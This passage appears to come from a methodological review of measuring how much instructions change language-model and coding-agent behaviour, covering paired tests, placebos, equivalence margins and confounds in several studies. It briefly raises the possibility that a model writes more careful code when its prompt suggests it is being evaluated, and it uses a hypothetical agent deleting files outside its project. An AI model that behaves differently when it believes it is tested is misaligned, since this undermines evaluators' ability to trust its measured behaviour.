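Huang and colleagues compared Harness-IF with ten other benchmarks and found that none of the ten fully controlled for default behaviour, although two did so partly. A few studies from 2026 do report how models behave without the instruction, or when they are very unlikely to have seen it.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents obey open-source projects' rules for AI-written code. In the baseline condition, the rule was somewhere in the project, but the agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. In another condition, the researchers quoted the rule in a file that the agent loads automatically. The table shows percent compliance with two kinds of rule, those that require disclosing AI help and those that require running certain checks.

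| Model | Disclosure, baseline | Disclosure, rule quoted | Checks, baseline | Checks, rule quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23 | 20 | 54 | 46 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 60 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 77 | 42 | 42 |

Quoting the rule on checks made no measurable difference to GPT-5.5's compliance, but its 92% score would look like the best instruction following in the table if only the instructed runs were reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on disclosure, at 77%, but quoting that rule raised its compliance by 40 points. Each figure comes from 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little. Some projects also have a submission form that asks about AI use, and the agents received it in both conditions. The disclosure baseline therefore isn't free of instructions, which may make the rule's effect look smaller than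 it is.

Coincidental compliance can also be negligible. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave three small open models 200 questions with and without each of five constraints: lowercase only, a single sentence, no commas, a question at the end, and the closing words "Hope this helps!" A response also had to answer the question adequately. The models' average scores were between 0.5% and 3.2% without the constraints and between 89.9% and 95.6% with them, so the instructions accounted for almost all of the compliance. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, which ended 16% of its answers with a question without being told to.

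These constraints resemble IFEval's, so IFEval's method doesn't always overstate the effect of instructions. A ban on commas is demanding for a model that writes several paragraphs, but a limit of 487 words doesn't constrain a one-line answer. When the compliance rate without the instruction is zero, as it was for McMillan's marker comment, the compliance rate with the instruction equals the instruction's effect.

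Researchers who study real projects can't choose only rules that models never follow without being told. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a field study of coding agents, found that agents followed 54.4% of the evaluated instructions in every commit (a saved set of changes) where they applied, and 37.3% in none. We would expect this pattern if many instructions either match what agents already do or have no effect, but researchers can't confirm that from commits made under the instructions.

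### When a small effect matters

A rule that a model usually satisfies by default can still be worth keeping if violations do serious harm. Suppose an agent deletes files outside its project folder in 0.5% of runs, and a rule against this lowers the figure to 0.05%. Compliance rises from 99.5% to 99.95%, less than half a percentage point. But over 100,000 runs, the rule prevents 450 of the 500 incidents, each of which could destroy someone's work.

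Against-prior accuracy would exclude this rule because it matches the default. A small comparison would probably miss the rule's effect too. If the agent breaks the rule in 0.5% of uninstructed runs, there is an 86% chance that 30 such runs will contain no violations. As Yang and colleagues note about their own results of zero, an event that never occurs in 30 runs could still have a true rate as high as 11.6%.

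Whether a rule matches a model's default behavior can also depend on the task, but Harness-IF gives each rule a single label. In one of its examples, two agents working on a task that invited explanation created extra documentation despite being told not to. On a one-line bug fix, they probably wouldn't have created any even without the rule. Averaging over many tasks like the bug fix would make the rule look useless.

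A tester would need more than 2,000 ordinary runs with the rule, and as many without it, to reliably detect a fall in violations from 0.5% to 0.05%. Testing on tasks that tempt the agent to break the rule would take far fewer runs, but the measured effect would apply to those tasks, not to the agent's everyday work.

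## What does a comparison with and without the instruction estimate?

Every task has two potential outcomes, Y(1) when the prompt contains the instruction and Y(0) when the same prompt omits it. Each is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the instruction on that task is Y(1) − Y(0). It is +1 if the model complies only because of the instruction, −1 if the instruction prevents compliance, and 0 if the instruction doesn't change whether the model complies.

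In a medical trial, a patient who takes a drug can't also go without it over the same weeks. Nobody sees both outcomes for one patient, so the trial can only compare averages. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* notes that a treatment with no average effect may still help many patients and harm as many others.

Both outcomes are easier to observe when testing an instruction, because a model can start twice from the same state and has no memory of the first run. If the model always gave the same output to the same input, one run with the instruction and one without it would reveal both outcomes.

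### The paired table

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions, once with the instruction to answer in at most 100 words and once without it. Each question is a task, and its two runs form a pair. The pairs fall into four groups:

| | Complies without the instruction | Doesn't comply without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the instruction | a = 120 | b = 40 | 160 |
| Doesn't comply with it | c = 10 | d = 30 | 40 |
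| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The compliance rate with the instruction, p1, is (a + b)/n, or 160/200 = 80%. The rate without it, p0, is (a + c)/n, or 130/200 = 65%. The instruction effect is the difference:

p1 − p0 = (a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

Here the difference is (40 − 10)/200, or 15 percentage points. An ordinary benchmark would count the 120 questions that got a short answer both times as successes, but they cancel in the subtraction. Only the 50 discordant pairs, where exactly one of the two runs complies, contribute to the difference.

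### How much of the room for improvement?

An instruction can't add 15 points to a model that already complies 90% of the time. To allow for this, some researchers divide the effect by the room that was left. *SkillsBench* (2026), a test of whether folders of instructions, reference material and scripts ("skills") help coding agents, reports this normalised gain next to the plain difference:

normalised gain = (p1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p0)

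In the example, the normalised gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or 43%. Of the 70 answers that were too long by default, a larger share, 40 or 57%, became short enough with the instruction. The normalised gain is lower because it also subtracts the ten answers that met the limit only without the instruction. Those ten are 8% of the default successes, and readers can't detect them from the 15-point difference or the 43%.

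Normalised gain is most useful when the default is already good. The earlier rule against deleting files outside a project raised compliance only from 99.5% to 99.95%, but that closed 90% of the gap to full compliance. The measure can also make very different instructions look alike. In the invented benchmark with a generous word limit and a ban on commas, the limit raised compliance from 96% to 98% and the ban from 4% to 60%, yet their normalised gains are 50% and 58%. If compliance with the word limit had instead fallen by four points, perhaps by chance, its normalised gain would have been −100%. Reporting p1 and p0 as well avoids most of this confusion.

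### Could the difference be chance?

The standard test for a paired table is McNemar's test. If the instruction made no difference, a discordant pair would be equally likely to fall into b or c, so the 50 discordant pairs should behave like 50 tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often such tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10:

p = 2 × [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 10)] ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000024

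C(50, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 50 tosses, and the factor of 2 covers an uneven split in either direction. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 42,000 experiments, so chance is a poor explanation.

The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the tester added 1,800 questions on which both runs complied, b and c would stay the same and so would p, but the effect would shrink from 15 points to 1.5. A 95% confidence interval is more informative. For paired data, the standard error of the effect is approximately

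√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n

which gives 3.4 points here and an interval from 8.4 to 21.6. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would widen it to between 6.4 and 23.6. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever both conditions use the same questions, because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.

With few discordant pairs, the exact test is too cautious. Even if all five of five discordant pairs favour the instruction, p is 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the test's false alarm rate in 9,595 situations with no real difference. At the 5% level, the rate can be as high as 5%, but the exact test averaged only 2%. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability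 of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For a split of 16 to 6, the exact test gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p version gives 0.035.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided McNemar test to detect whether changes that make a language model cheaper to run have reduced its accuracy. A two-sided test is usually better for testing instructions, because an instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect.

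### When the same task can go either way

The example so far has assumed that the model always gives the same output for a given prompt, but normally its output varies. Suppose the model stays under 100 words half the time on a question, with or without the instruction. If we run it once each way, only the instructed run will comply in about a quarter of pairs, and only the uninstructed run will comply in another quarter. On 200 such questions, b and c would each be about 50, so the instruction would appear to have changed 100 answers even though it had no effect on how often the model complied.

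The average effect survives this, because the chance differences in b and c tend to cancel. The number of changed tasks doesn't. At least three quite different situations would produce the example's table, on average:

| | Always complies | Never complies | Changed by the instruction | Complies half the time in both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | 120 | 30 | 40 from never to always, 10 from always to never | 0 |
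| Some random outputs | 110 | 20 | 30 from never to always | 40 |
| A partial effect | 80 | 20 | 100 from 50% to 80% | 0 |

The effect is 15 points in every row. In the first row, where outputs are fixed, the instruction made ten answers worse. In the second row, it made none worse, and the ten apparent losses are noise. In the third row, it influenced the answers to 100 questions, twice the number of discordant pairs, but did not determine the outcome of any of them.

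Repeating the runs separates these cases. With ten runs per condition, a question where the instruction stopped the model from answering briefly would go from ten short answers to none, while a question where the length varied at random would have about five in each condition. The tester calculates a compliance rate for each task in each condition, subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over tasks.

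Repeated runs shouldn't count as extra tasks, because twenty questions with ten runs each provide less evidence about questions in general than 200 different questions do. A simple way to account for this is to resample by task. The software draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all of a task's runs together. It recalculates the effect, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, resamples this way. The same problem arises when tasks come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that taking the groups into account could triple the standard error.

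### More runs or more tasks?

Miller gives a formula for the smallest effect that a paired comparison will detect 80% of the time, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With K runs per condition on each of n tasks, it is

δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₀²/K) ÷ n]

The term ω² measures how much the true effect varies from task to task. The terms σ₁² and σ₀² are the average variances between repeated runs of a task, with and without the instruction. Adding tasks shrinks everything under the root, but adding runs shrinks only the σ₁² and σ₀² terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Infinitely many runs would reduce it only to about 6.6.

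Repeating runs is often worthwhile. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that randomness between runs usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Wang compared the correctness of different models' answers, so the balance may differ for comparisons with and without an instruction.

Wang also distinguishes two effects a tester might want to know. The first is the effect on these particular 200 questions, for which only the randomness between runs matters. The second is the effect on questions of this kind, for which the choice of questions matters too. A company with a fixed set of 20 nightly jobs may care only about the first, but anyone writing a rule for requests that haven't arrived yet needs the second.

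Setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeating runs can change the quantity under study. Suppose compliance depends on a single token, which the model picks with probability 0.55 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. At the normal temperature, the effect is 40 points. At zero, the software always takes the more likely token, so the model complies every time with or without the instruction, and the measured effect is zero. If an instruction raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.55, the measured effect at zero temperature would be 100 points instead of 10. For similar reasons, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

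### Finding the tasks that an instruction harms

After a comparison, someone might switch the instruction off for the tasks where the model did worse with it. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, tested this idea on 8,769 public runs from SkillsBench. These runs measure task success, not compliance, but the arithmetic is the same. They compared results with and without skills in 1,531 combinations of a task and an agent, most of which had three runs per condition.

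Skills appeared to lower the score in 206 combinations. To check this, Zhang and Long held out one run per condition, used the other runs to identify the apparent losses, and then measured those losses in the held-out runs. The average loss fell from 55.6 points to 6.9. The 95% interval for the held-out loss, 0.7 to 12.9, excludes zero, so some of the harm was probably real, but most of the apparent loss did not recur.

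Zhang and Long also simulated a policy of skipping the skill wherever the agent already scored at least 80% without it. On the recorded runs, this policy seemed to beat always loading the skill by 2.7 points. It seemed to win by 3.5 points after they randomly shuffled the labels "with" and "without", which removes any real effect. On runs they had set aside, the gain was almost zero. They explain that an agent that succeeds 70% of the time with or without the skill will succeed in all three runs without it about a third of the time. The policy then skips the skill and gets a score of 100%, although the agent's chance of succeeding on the next run is still 70%.

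Repeated runs can show whether the instruction affects an individual task, but it may take many of them. If a question yields five short answers out of ten without the instruction and eight out of ten with it, an exact test gives p = 0.35. A tester can be confident about the average effect over 200 questions and still not know which of them the instruction affected.

Even if we knew a task's compliance rates with and without the instruction exactly, we couldn't tell how many runs the instruction changed. If compliance rises from 50% to 80%, the instruction may have made 30% of runs switch to complying and none switch away, or made 50% switch to complying and 20% switch away. Fixing the random seed doesn't really solve this, because once the prompts differ, the same random numbers sample from different probabilities.

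### Floors and ceilings

A model's default behavior limits what a comparison can show. An instruction can't lower compliance if the model never complies without it, or raise compliance if the model always does. In Zhang and Long's data, 60% of the combinations had a score of zero without the skill, so no loss was possible. In another 14%, every run without the skill succeeded, so no gain was possible. The number of gains and losses in such data therefore depends partly on how the model performs without the skill.

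A ceiling doesn't prove that an instruction is useless, since it may matter on harder tasks or with another model. A score of zero in both conditions may mean that the instruction had no effect, or that it changed the output too little to pass. For example, every poem a small model writes may contain the letter "e", with or without an instruction to avoid it, even if the instruction greatly reduces the number of e's. Counting the e's would detect that reduction, which a pass-or-fail score would miss.

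A very low default can also mean that the prompt lacks a fact the model needs. One SkillsBench task asked for the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate. The scoring script accepted only answers within 0.01 km of a reference value, which depended on a map projection given only in the skill. The average score rose from 3.8% to 71.2% with the skill. Three tasks with such gaps made up 4% of the combinations but 17% of the total gain. The comparison correctly estimates the effect of adding the text, but part of that effect may come from giving the agent information that the scoring script required. Some of the effect may also come from adding any text, which a placebo instruction can help rule out.

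### When the comparison finds nothing

Suppose a different instruction gives b = 12 and c = 10 on the 200 questions. The effect is one point and McNemar's test gives p = 0.83. A test with 20 questions, b = 1 and c = 1 would also find no significant difference. But the 95% interval runs from −3.6 to +5.6 points with 200 questions, and from roughly −14 to +14 with 20. The smaller test could easily have missed an effect as large as the 15 points in the main example.

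To show that an instruction makes no important difference, the tester must first choose an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would be important. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. With a margin of five points, one test has to reject an effect of −5 or lower and the other an effect of +5 or higher, each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. For b = 12 and c = 10, the interval runs from −2.9 to +4.9, so the result narrowly passes with a margin of five points and fails with a margin of two.

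The number of tasks required depends on the share of discordant pairs, D, and the margin, m:

n = 8.56 × D ÷ m²

This gives an 80% chance of passing if the true effect is exactly zero. With 11% discordant pairs, a five-point margin requires about 380 tasks and a two-point margin about 2,400. A nonzero true effect requires more tasks. The formula in Singh's paper uses 6.18 instead of 8.56, which gives only about a 60% chance of passing.

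Singh applied the method to compressed models, which need less memory than the originals, and audited 16 published claims that compression had done no meaningful harm. None of the 16 had a numerical margin set in advance. In a larger set of 1,707 comparisons, 145 compressed models had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but 128 of those got different questions right. Similarly, an instruction can change many individual answers and still have an average effect of zero.

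A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points to judge whether a model's scores in the two languages were equivalent. McNemar's test detected a difference for four models, but no difference exceeded 4.8 points, so their scores counted as equivalent.

The right margin depends on how much harm a violation does. Five points may be fine for a rule about answer length. But with a five-point margin, the rule against deleting files would count as making no difference even though it prevents nine out of ten incidents. Researchers also need to choose the margin before seeing the results if they want to call the conditions equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its own results, so it treats them only as "exclusion bounds", meaning that the data rule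 out effects at least that large.

### The configuration-file experiment

McMillan's experiment with Claude Code avoids several of these problems because the assistant never wrote the `// @tracked` marker by default. The effect, the normalised gain and the share of default failures fixed are therefore all 67.7%. Use of the marker also rose from zero to 56.7% on a second, larger project, and from zero to 54.9% on the original project with another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

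The uninstructed runs had no configuration file, so this comparison removed about 250 lines of text, not just the rule. That hardly matters for an arbitrary marker, since nothing else in the file would make an assistant write it, but it could matter a great deal for a rule about tidy code, because the other lines might also encourage tidiness.

The unit of observation is less clear. The 529 functions written with the file came from 50 sessions, and functions from the same session share a history, so they aren't independent. The number of functions per session also varies by job. Across all the runs with a configuration file, two of the five coding jobs produced about one function per session and had compliance rates of 83% and 84%, while the sidebar job produced 17.5 functions per session and had a rate of 45%. Counting every function equally gives an average of about 63%, but counting every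 job equally gives 71%. The first average estimates how often a function will have the marker, and the second estimates how well the rule works on a typical job.

McMillan's main aim was to find out whether the layout of the instructions matters. The rule stayed in the main file while its surroundings changed, with 50 sessions per condition:

| What changed | Conditions | Functions with the marker, % |
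|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, end | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | one, two, four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| A contradictory rule in a second file | absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

The contradictory rule told the assistant not to put such comments inside functions. Because the default is zero, each figure also estimates the rule's effect under that layout. None of the four features made a detectable difference.

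Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule at the end of the file than at the top, and 6.0 points lower with four files than with one. McMillan gives a margin of error of 5.9 points for both differences, so each interval runs from about −12 to zero, and the true loss could be ten points. The intervals therefore don't support McMillan's conclusion that the study rules out effects above about six points.

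The margin of error is probably too small, because it matches what one would calculate if all the functions were independent. If a session has 16 functions and the correlation between any two is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times as large, and the margin of error doubles to about 12 points. McMillan's main tests, which allow for differences between sessions and jobs, also found no effect of position (p = 0.83) or number of files (p = 0.19). These tests support the claim that the study detected no effect, but not the six-point limit.

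The evidence against an effect is stronger for file length and contradiction. McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They favoured no effect by about ten to one for length and nineteen to one for contradiction. The length analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, so it is less informative about the 7.7-point gap between files of 25 and 250 lines. The contradiction test covered rules in the middle and at the end of the file, but not at the top.

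Compliance changed more within sessions than between layouts. On average, the odds of a function carrying the marker (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of non-compliance) fell by 5.6% with each additional function. If that rate were constant, an 80% chance of compliance at the start of a session would fall to about 63% after 15 more functions. The actual decline was uneven. The odds fell by 17% per function for the analytics dashboard but had no overall trend for the login system. Among sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but 55% of the functions after it still had the marker, so the assistant had not simply lost the rule.

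McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs to be replicated. The pattern also doesn't show that session length causes the decline, because assistants write different kinds of code at different stages. In the dashboard sessions, compliance fell from 98% early on to 14% late in files for reusable parts of the interface, but stayed high in files for whole pages.

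The marker gives a very clean baseline, but it is unlike many ordinary coding rules, which Huang and colleagues found that agents tend to follow without being told. McMillan leaves open whether the compliance rates apply to more demanding rules, such as always running the tests before reporting that a job is finished. An assistant often does that anyway, so testing such a rule would require comparison runs with only that line removed from the file.

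## What must stay the same between the two runs?

Suppose one line in a coding agent's instruction file tells it to run the tests before it reports that a job is finished, and a tester compares runs with and without that line. The prompts differ only by that line, but the runs can differ in other ways. Any other difference that changes how often the agent runs the tests will look like an effect of the line.

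Some of these differences are in capacity (the resources a run may use), and others are in protocol (how the tester carries out and scores a run).

| | What differs | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Model version | The provider updates the model between the two sets of runs, and the new version tests more often by default. |
| Capacity | Tokens | A higher limit in one set leaves the agent enough tokens to reach the testing stage. |
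| Capacity | Turns | A lower limit in one set ends runs just before the agent would have tested. |
| Capacity | Context | Extra files or a longer conversation in one set also mention testing. |
| Capacity | Memory | Notes saved during an instructed run remain available in an uninstructed one, which hides the effect. |
| Capacity | Tools | The test command works on only one of the two machines. |
| Protocol | Tasks | One set has more jobs that come with tests. |
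| Protocol | Seeds | One set happens to get luckier random draws. |
| Protocol | Software version | An update to the harness adds its own reminder to test. |
| Protocol | Stopping rule | The harness ends one set of runs at the first "done" and lets the other set continue. |
| Protocol | Grader | The script that reads the logs recognises one test command but not another. |

### Changes that arrive together

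Instructions often change as part of a larger revision, which makes it impossible to separate their effect from that of the other changes. In the career-reflection trial, participants in the first study found the agent repetitive, so the team rewrote its system prompt for the second study. The model stayed the same, but the participants were new. Nepal and colleagues treat differences in the agent's behaviour between the two studies as descriptive, because either the prompt or the participants could explain them.

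*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report on making agents cheaper to run, includes a comparison in which output capacity changed along with the instruction. On a set of maths questions, the report's prompt told the model to give its answer first and had an output limit of 256 tokens, while the comparison prompt had a limit of 4,096. The scores were 29.4% and 21.3%, respectively. Because the wording and the limit both changed, we can't tell how much of the eight-point difference came from each.

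Both runs must give the agent the same memory, because a difference in memory alone can change the results. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents 15 experiments to find out why a simulated production system was failing and recommend a repair. An answer was accepted if the repair worked and the agent explained the cause correctly. Normally an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes. When the researchers gave it the whole history instead, the share of accepted answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 41% to 56%. If the runs with an instruction had included the whole history and the runs without one had not, even a useless instruction would have seemed to add 15 points.

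A fault in the grader can have an even larger effect. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the software that passed on a judge's verdicts changed "True" to "true", but the program that read them recognised only the capitalised form. The agent scored 3.1%. After the researchers fixed this and changed some timing rules, new runs of two harnesses with the same model scored 37.5% and 40.6%.

Testers also have to decide how to count runs that never finish. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, had agents solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. One model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was right in 83.1% of all runs but in 95.3% of the runs that produced an answer. Either measure is legitimate, but a comparison has to use the same one for both conditions.

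Leaving out failed runs is risky if the instruction affects which runs fail. With another model, Mistral Large 3, 340 of 1,000 runs ended in a server error, mostly because the harness required a tool call on the first turn and the model wrote ordinary text instead. An instruction to explain the plan before starting would probably cause more of these errors, and the remaining runs in the two conditions would then not be comparable.

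Sorting runs by something that happened during them causes a similar problem. In the arithmetic study, each calculator call had a 15% chance of returning a wrong number, so runs with many calls were more likely to contain one, and many of those runs were already going badly. Nemotron's accuracy was about 26 points lower in runs with at least one wrong number than in runs with none. When Adeniji and colleagues instead split the runs by whether the first call was wrong, which depended only on chance, the gap was 8.4 points. Comparing runs in which an agent opened a rule file with runs in which it didn't has the same weakness, since the agent may open more files on harder jobs.

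### Instructions that make a model spend more

Two conditions with the same limits can still use different numbers of tokens. Suppose a coding agent normally stops after about 20,000 tokens and passes all the tests in 50% of runs. When a tester adds the instruction "keep working until all the tests pass", the agent uses about 40,000 tokens and succeeds in 70% of runs. The total effect of the instruction is 20 percentage points.

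Now suppose the tester limits both conditions to 20,000 tokens, and the instructed agent succeeds in 54% of runs. Under this limit, the effect is only four points. Most of the earlier gain depended on the extra tokens that the instruction caused the agent to use.

The total effect is the change a developer will see after adding the line, including a higher bill. The effect at equal token use measures whether the line helps the agent make better use of its tokens. This second effect depends on the token limit and on how the uninstructed agent uses its tokens. With 40,000 tokens, for example, a developer could run the uninstructed agent twice and keep whichever result passes. If the two attempts were independent, at least one would pass 75% of the time, which is higher than the pass rate with the instruction.

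To compare runs at equal token use, the tester should set a token limit before they start and, ideally, repeat the comparison at several limits. Selecting runs that happened to use the same number of tokens also sorts them by what happened during the run. An agent that succeeds usually stops early, while one that fails may continue until the limit, so the length of a run depends partly on whether the agent succeeds.

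Limits on the number of experiments a model can run can affect its results as much as many instructions do. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, raising the limit from 15 to 30 increased Claude Opus 5.5's share of accepted answers from 17% to 30%. With only eight experiments, the share of its repairs that worked fell from 39% to 26%, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

### The token-budget experiment

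Companies that limit an agent's tokens must decide whether to tell the agent. If they introduce the limit and announce it at the same time, they can't know whether the limit or the announcement changed the agent's work. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) varied the limit and the announcement separately in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They also added a placebo instruction, a sentence of similar length that asks for nothing relevant.

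The main experiment used 136 short Python programs, each with a bug. The model, a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, tried to fix each program. After each attempt, it was told how many hidden tests its version had passed and could try again, for up to ten turns. A run counted as a success if any version passed every test. Each condition had 544 runs, four per program, and every condition used the same list of seeds.

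In three conditions, the harness enforced a budget of 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. The other two had only a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. The budget sentence stated the number of tokens and that both input and output counted. The placebo sentence described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations".

| Condition | Budget enforced | Added sentence | Programs repaired, % | Tokens per run |
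|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | 73.5 | 10,088 |
| Information only | No | Budget | 76.5 | 9,281 |
| Silent | Yes | None | 53.5 | 630 |
| Placebo | Yes | Unrelated | 60.7 | 602 |
| Announced | Yes | Budget | 57.9 | 609 |

Enforcing the budget without telling the model lowered the repair rate by 20 points, but also reduced the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. The prompts were identical, so both changes are effects of capacity alone.

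Announcing the enforced budget seemed to recover part of the loss. Agents that were told the budget did 4.4 points better than agents that were not, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 8.1. If the researchers had run only those two conditions, they could have concluded that agents plan better when they know their budget, which is roughly what they had predicted.

The placebo rules out that conclusion. This unrelated sentence raised the repair rate by 7.2 points compared with adding no sentence (interval 4.0 to 10.5), which was more than the announcement did. The repair rate was 2.8 points lower with the announcement than with the placebo (interval for the difference −6.2 to +0.7). The researchers had decided in advance that differences under ten points would be too small to matter, and the whole interval is within that margin.

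Other ways of telling the model its budget did no better. With a countdown of the remaining tokens on every turn, the repair rate was 58.0%, compared with 58.7% with an unrelated line in the same place. When the model was told to plan its work and stay within the budget, the rate was 56.5%. These conditions had only 138 runs each, so modest effects are still possible.

It isn't clear why an unrelated sentence would help. Nabi and colleagues think any added sentence may shift the model's output, whatever its content. But they tested only one placebo wording for the main comparison, and it mentions evaluations. A model may write more careful code when its prompt suggests it is being tested, so the placebo may not have been neutral.

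The size of the placebo effect is also uncertain. With a tighter budget of 1,000 tokens, the silent condition repaired 57.4% of programs, the placebo condition 61.5% and the announced condition 57.4%, so the placebo gained about four points over silence and the announcement gained nothing. The silent agent also did better with 1,000 tokens than with 1,532, which is odd because a larger budget can only allow more attempts. The tighter test used three runs per program instead of four, so the silent result at 1,532 tokens may have been somewhat low by chance, which would inflate both gains over silence at that budget.

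The information-only condition has no placebo of its own. It did 2.9 points better than the baseline, but an unrelated sentence might have produced the same gain.

The results also may not apply to other agents. The tasks were single functions, while many coding agents work across whole projects and have more chances to plan how they use a budget. Most of the evidence comes from one small open model. A second, smaller model repaired 11% of programs without a budget and none with one, so its results could not show any benefit from announcing the budget.

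Most importantly for questions about instructions, the experiment measured task success rather than obedience. The budget sentence didn't ask the model to do anything. When the budget was stated but not enforced, 121 of 544 runs continued to the 40,000-token ceiling, compared with 136 in the baseline. This is hardly disobedience, because the harness prompted the model to try again after each failure. The experiment shows how a comparison can lead us to attribute an effect to a sentence's meaning when any sentence might have the same effect, but it doesn't show that models ignore budgets they could control.

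### Neutral text and mismatched instructions

An instruction makes a prompt longer and adds text that resembles guidance, whether or not it fits the task. Jiang and colleagues separated these two changes in an experiment with ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an egg and putting it in the fridge. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 2,133 chores, with up to 50 steps for each. Its instructions had one paragraph for that kind of chore and one of general advice.

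The researchers removed each paragraph separately and then both together. They also tested two conditions that replaced text instead of removing it. In the neutral condition, they replaced the instructions with meaningless symbols, and the software checked before every request that the prompt had exactly the same number of tokens as the original. In the mismatched condition, they kept the general advice but replaced the other paragraph with one from a different kind of chore. The table gives averages over three seeds.

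| Guidance in the prompt | Chores completed, % | Thousands of tokens per chore | Model calls per chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 65.7 | 31.4 | 26.7 |
| Chore-specific only | 62.0 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| General only | 49.2 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| General, plus the wrong chore's paragraph | 48.3 | 43.3 | 34.2 |
| Neutral symbols of the same length | 41.4 | 43.3 | 35.9 |
| None | 41.7 | 34.1 | 35.7 |

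The neutral text made almost no difference, so the 24-point gain from the full instructions doesn't come from a longer prompt. Adding the right paragraph to the general advice raised completion by 16.5 points, while adding the wrong one, in the mismatched condition, lowered it by about one point. Both paragraphs were real guidance in a similar style, so the model must have been using the information about the chore in the right one.

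Extra token use doesn't explain the gain either. The fully instructed agent used fewer tokens than the agent with no guidance, despite its longer prompt, because it made about nine fewer calls per chore. The agent in the neutral condition had a prompt as long as the fully instructed agent's but used 38% more tokens, because more of its attempts failed and continued.

The neutral text consisted of symbols, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an ordinary sentence would have had an effect like the one in the budget experiment. The experiment again measured success at the task, but a test of obedience would need to check whether the agent did the specific things the guidance called for.

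The position of added text can matter as well as its length. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull et al., 2026) gave simulated trading agents a mandate, such as preserving capital, either once at the start or again before every decision. Repeating the mandate also puts new text just before each decision, so a third group received regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same place. The researchers concluded that the reminder's content mattered, not its position, though they ran this control on only some of their models and markets.

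In the main flat-market results, the reminder moved cautious agents closer to their target share of cash in 17 of 18 models, but moved aggressive agents further from theirs in 16 of 18. These opposite effects would be hard to explain if the reminders worked only by adding text near the decision. The results also show that repeating an instruction can make an agent follow its mandate less closely.

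Placebos can also change a model's internal activity. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder meant to stop models from seeing false correlations with a placebo reminder of about the same length, which asked only for things like a clear, properly formatted choice. Both changed internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially increased features related to analysis and causal reasoning. So a change in internal activity after someone adds an instruction doesn't by itself show that the model has registered the instruction's particular meaning.

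### Placebos that do harm

Adding a phrase that asks for nothing new can also make a model perform much worse. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added phrases such as "without generating unrelated text" to ordinary questions. Nobody wants unrelated text, so the phrase should change nothing. The researchers made 80 versions by combining ten adjectives like "irrelevant" with eight nouns common in the models' training instructions, such as "answers" and "questions".

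The largest of their three models, FLAN-UL2, normally answered 53.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The effect of the phrase depended heavily on the noun:

| Noun in the phrase | Change in MMLU score, points |
|---|---|
| answers | −1.2 |
| summaries | −3.7 |
| articles | −16.3 |
| words | −22.0 |
| questions | −35.1 |

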